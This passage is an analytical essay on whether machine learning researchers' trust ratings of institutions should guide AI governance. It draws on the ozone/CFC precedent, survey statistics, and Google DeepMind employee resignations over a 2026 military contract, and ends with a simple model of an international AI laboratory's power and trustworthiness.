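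One of Haas's cases is the control of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone high in the atmosphere. Other scientists reported large ozone losses over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs in 1987. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas argues that atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Most importantly, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, which changed the situation for every other government and firm.

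Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) give more credit to DuPont's economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable and DuPont had already found promising substitutes, so international rules could give it a better market. They also count the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation as causes. The two accounts are partly compatible, because scientists discovered the hole. But if Maxwell and Briscoe are right, expert advice succeeded partly because the most important company stood to gain from it, an advantage AI researchers can't count on having.

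Haas also accepts that the balance of power between states limits what experts can achieve. He cites a study in the same journal issue on economic planning after the Second World War, which found that experts could reach agreement only in areas away from political conflict. AI is now central to military and economic competition, so it is harder for experts to influence than most issues.

Zhang and colleagues call machine learning researchers an "emerging epistemic community", and their survey partly supports this. On values, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, and 59% agreed that research institutions should discuss a paper's ethical implications before publishing it. On standards of evidence, 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Researchers agree less about causes. The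 scientists in Haas's case study came to agree on what CFCs did to ozone, while O'Donovan and colleagues stress how divided AI researchers are about the technology's future.

The ozone scientists' influence also came from their knowledge of the atmosphere, not from their opinion of the United Nations Environment Programme, which hosted the negotiations. This example is therefore a good reason to listen to machine learning researchers about what AI systems do, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the institutions that govern AI.

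### Objections and replies

Experts in machine learning may not know how institutions work, such as how a treaty body makes decisions. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that the 350 foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules. Machine learning researchers had rated their trust in the two governments at 0.94 and 0.38 respectively. These answers don't conflict, because the foreign policy experts were predicting and the researchers were rating intentions. But anyone designing an institution needs both kinds of judgment, and the trust survey covers only intentions.

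Researchers do have direct experience of some of the organizations, including employers, funders and the societies that run their conferences. A reader could reasonably give more weight to ratings of Google from people who have worked there than to ratings of Tencent from people who have only read about it. The published results don't allow this weighting because they separate academics from industry researchers but don't identify individual employers.

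Another objection is that scientific associations are the researchers' own organizations. In Mayer and colleagues' model, benevolence means good will toward the person doing the trusting, whereas the survey asked about the interests of the public. An association that looks after its members well could earn a high rating from them without doing much for anyone else.

More respondents would not solve this problem. Each rating can be written as

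rating = actual trustworthiness + shared error + individual error

Averaging more ratings reduces the effect of individual errors but not of an error that all the raters share. If the whole profession overrated its own societies by 0.5, the mean would be 0.5 too high even with 10,000 ratings.

Favoritism cannot explain the whole top group's scores, though. The EU and the UN aren't researchers' own institutions, and both scored well. The American public also rated university researchers as highly as any institution in 2018. Scientific organizations scored 0.62 points above OpenAI on a scale from 0 to 3, which is a large gap for favoritism alone to explain.

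The top-rated bodies might also lose trust if they gained power. As Zhang and colleagues point out, these bodies had a fairly small role in developing and managing AI, so they had made few decisions that could anger anyone. DeepMind's history shows how early commitments can fail under pressure. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the terms of its 2014 sale to Google ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology, Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. In 2018 the company also pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. But in 2026 Google agreed to supply AI for classified military work.

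The best reply is that respondents had to imagine each body with power, and the EU already had a lot of it. The EU had passed binding data protection rules for technology companies before 2019 and still scored 1.98. But scientific associations have no similar record of using power, so their score is less reliable than the EU's.

The respondents were also mostly male and academic. The gender imbalance probably matters little for the scores. Even if the 0.12-point gap between men's and other respondents' ratings is real, a sample with 50% men instead of 91% would lower the average score by only

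(0.91 − 0.50) × 0.12 ≈ 0.05

But even a perfectly balanced sample of researchers would have no democratic mandate. People who live under an institution's decisions should have a say in who makes them, and knowing about neural networks doesn't entitle anyone to a larger say.

This objection defeats only the view that researchers' ratings should decide the matter. Elected governments can still treat the ratings as advice, as they do with other expert opinion. AI professionals also seem to distinguish between trusting an institution and thinking it should be responsible. In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, support for giving national governments responsibility was much higher than trust in the US government.

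### Do researchers act on their trust?

Some researchers act on their distrust of an institution, even at considerable personal sacrifice. But people can also cooperate with an institution they distrust. Mayer and colleagues give several reasons, including the threat of punishment and a lack of alternatives. Trust in an institution therefore doesn't reliably predict cooperation with it, or vice versa.

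In the 2019 survey, researchers who opposed military work said what they would do if their own organization took it on. Among those who opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the work and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Fewer than 1% said they would do nothing, compared with 4% of opponents of surveillance work and 8% of opponents of logistics work. These were predictions about a hypothetical decision, and fewer people may actually resign because leaving a job is harder than keeping it.

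Google's employees have faced such a decision twice. In 2018 thousands of them protested and several resigned, and Google gave up Project Maven. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that almost 600 employees signed an open letter in 2026 against a classified contract with the Pentagon, after news leaked that Google was close to a deal. The number of signatures later reached about a thousand, but Google signed the contract.

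The protest may have been smaller for reasons other than greater trust in the military. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that many staff didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven said that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organize. Competitors had accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that it was not alone.

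Several researchers left Google DeepMind. Alex Turner, a research scientist, had written a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight and sent it to Hassabis. By his account, the senior policy staff who received it never replied, and he learned from a group chat that the contract had been signed. He left on 9 June 2026 without another job. Turner also criticized Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, for staying despite having signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. Dean later left too, which Turner welcomed in a comment under *Why I left Google DeepMind*, but Turner did not say whether Dean left because of the contract.

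Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October 2026, joined in 2023 with what she called "a high opinion of DeepMind". She worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. Biddle reports that she began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud computing and AI to Israel. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, using sick leave and vacation time.

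Liguori and a colleague doubted different parts of Google's trustworthiness. Liguori said she had lost confidence that Google was true to its stated values, which is a doubt about integrity. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned earlier that month, said Google's oversight was inadequate and that it seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI, which is largely a doubt about ability. Both statements appear in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work") (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC interviews. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts under its AI principles, lets staff raise concerns safely and forbids retaliation.

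People who leave quietly or stay unhappily are much harder to count. Liguori said that colleagues feared retaliation and that her contract in principle barred her from criticizing Google for life. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that her challenge has since helped force Google to reverse its position on silencing former staff.

CSET's 2020 survey found that other specialists are open to military work. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) suggests that interesting problems and the Pentagon's budget attract them. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) says that the chance to do non-combat work was a strong incentive for those with a negative view of the Pentagon. These people may care more about the particular project than about the institution behind it.

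No known study has linked researchers' measured trust to the jobs they later took, refused or left. The 2019 data could provide a first step. Respondents gave 162 ratings of their own country's military, and the software asked each person about two of three military applications, chosen at random. About 108 people should therefore have both rated their military and answered the question about autonomous weapons. The standard error of a correlation between the two answers would be roughly

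1 / √(108 − 3) ≈ 0.10

which is small enough to detect a correlation of about 0.2. Only the original team can run this test. Even a strong correlation would link trust only to opinions about weapons work. To link it to conduct, researchers would have to measure trust first and then follow people's careers for several years.

### A trusted laboratory without power

Researchers might trust a proposed international AI laboratory that has no money or authority. Such a laboratory would have good will and perhaps integrity, but almost no ability. The 2019 score of 2.08 for a research organization modeled on CERN can't be applied to it directly, because respondents rated a body that could strongly shape AI.

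A laboratory without legal powers could still act as an epistemic community. Researchers might volunteer their time, and governments might listen to its advice. But it would depend on AI companies more than the ozone scientists depended on DuPont, because those scientists could measure the atmosphere without a company's permission. The laboratory could examine models that anyone can download, but companies could refuse it access to their most advanced ones. It would also need expensive computers to do much with either kind of model.

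A simple model shows what such a laboratory lacks. Let *k* be the share of important decisions about AI that an institution controls, and *p* the probability that it makes each one in the public interest. If a good decision is worth 1 and a bad one costs 1, its expected effect is

*k* × (*p* − (1 − *p*)) = *k*(2*p* − 1)

| | *k* | *p* | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted laboratory without power | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
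| Powerful government with mixed motives | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Laboratory with some power | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Same government under better safeguards | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.16 |

The numbers in this example are invented, but they illustrate that a trusted body achieves nothing without power. Governments could improve matters by giving power to a trusted body or by making a powerful body more trustworthy. In this example, a modest improvement in the government does as much good as moving a fifth of all decisions to the laboratory. A low trust score can therefore be a reason to add safeguards to an institution instead of replacing it.

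The model also assumes that *p* stays the same when *k* rises, which is doubtful. Member governments would provide the money and would want influence over appointments and research. If the laboratory had authority, companies would have a reason to lobby it. Turner concluded from his time at Google DeepMind that society can't rely on well-meaning people to stand firm, and he called for binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve. An international laboratory would need similar protections, even if researchers trusted its founders.

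Member governments could start by giving the laboratory one narrow power, such as the right to test advanced models before release and publish the results. They would also have to pay for its computers and staff. Their legislatures could approve the treaty, which would provide the democratic consent that researchers cannot give. The first real evidence that the laboratory could be trusted would come when it published a result that embarrassed a large company or a member government.
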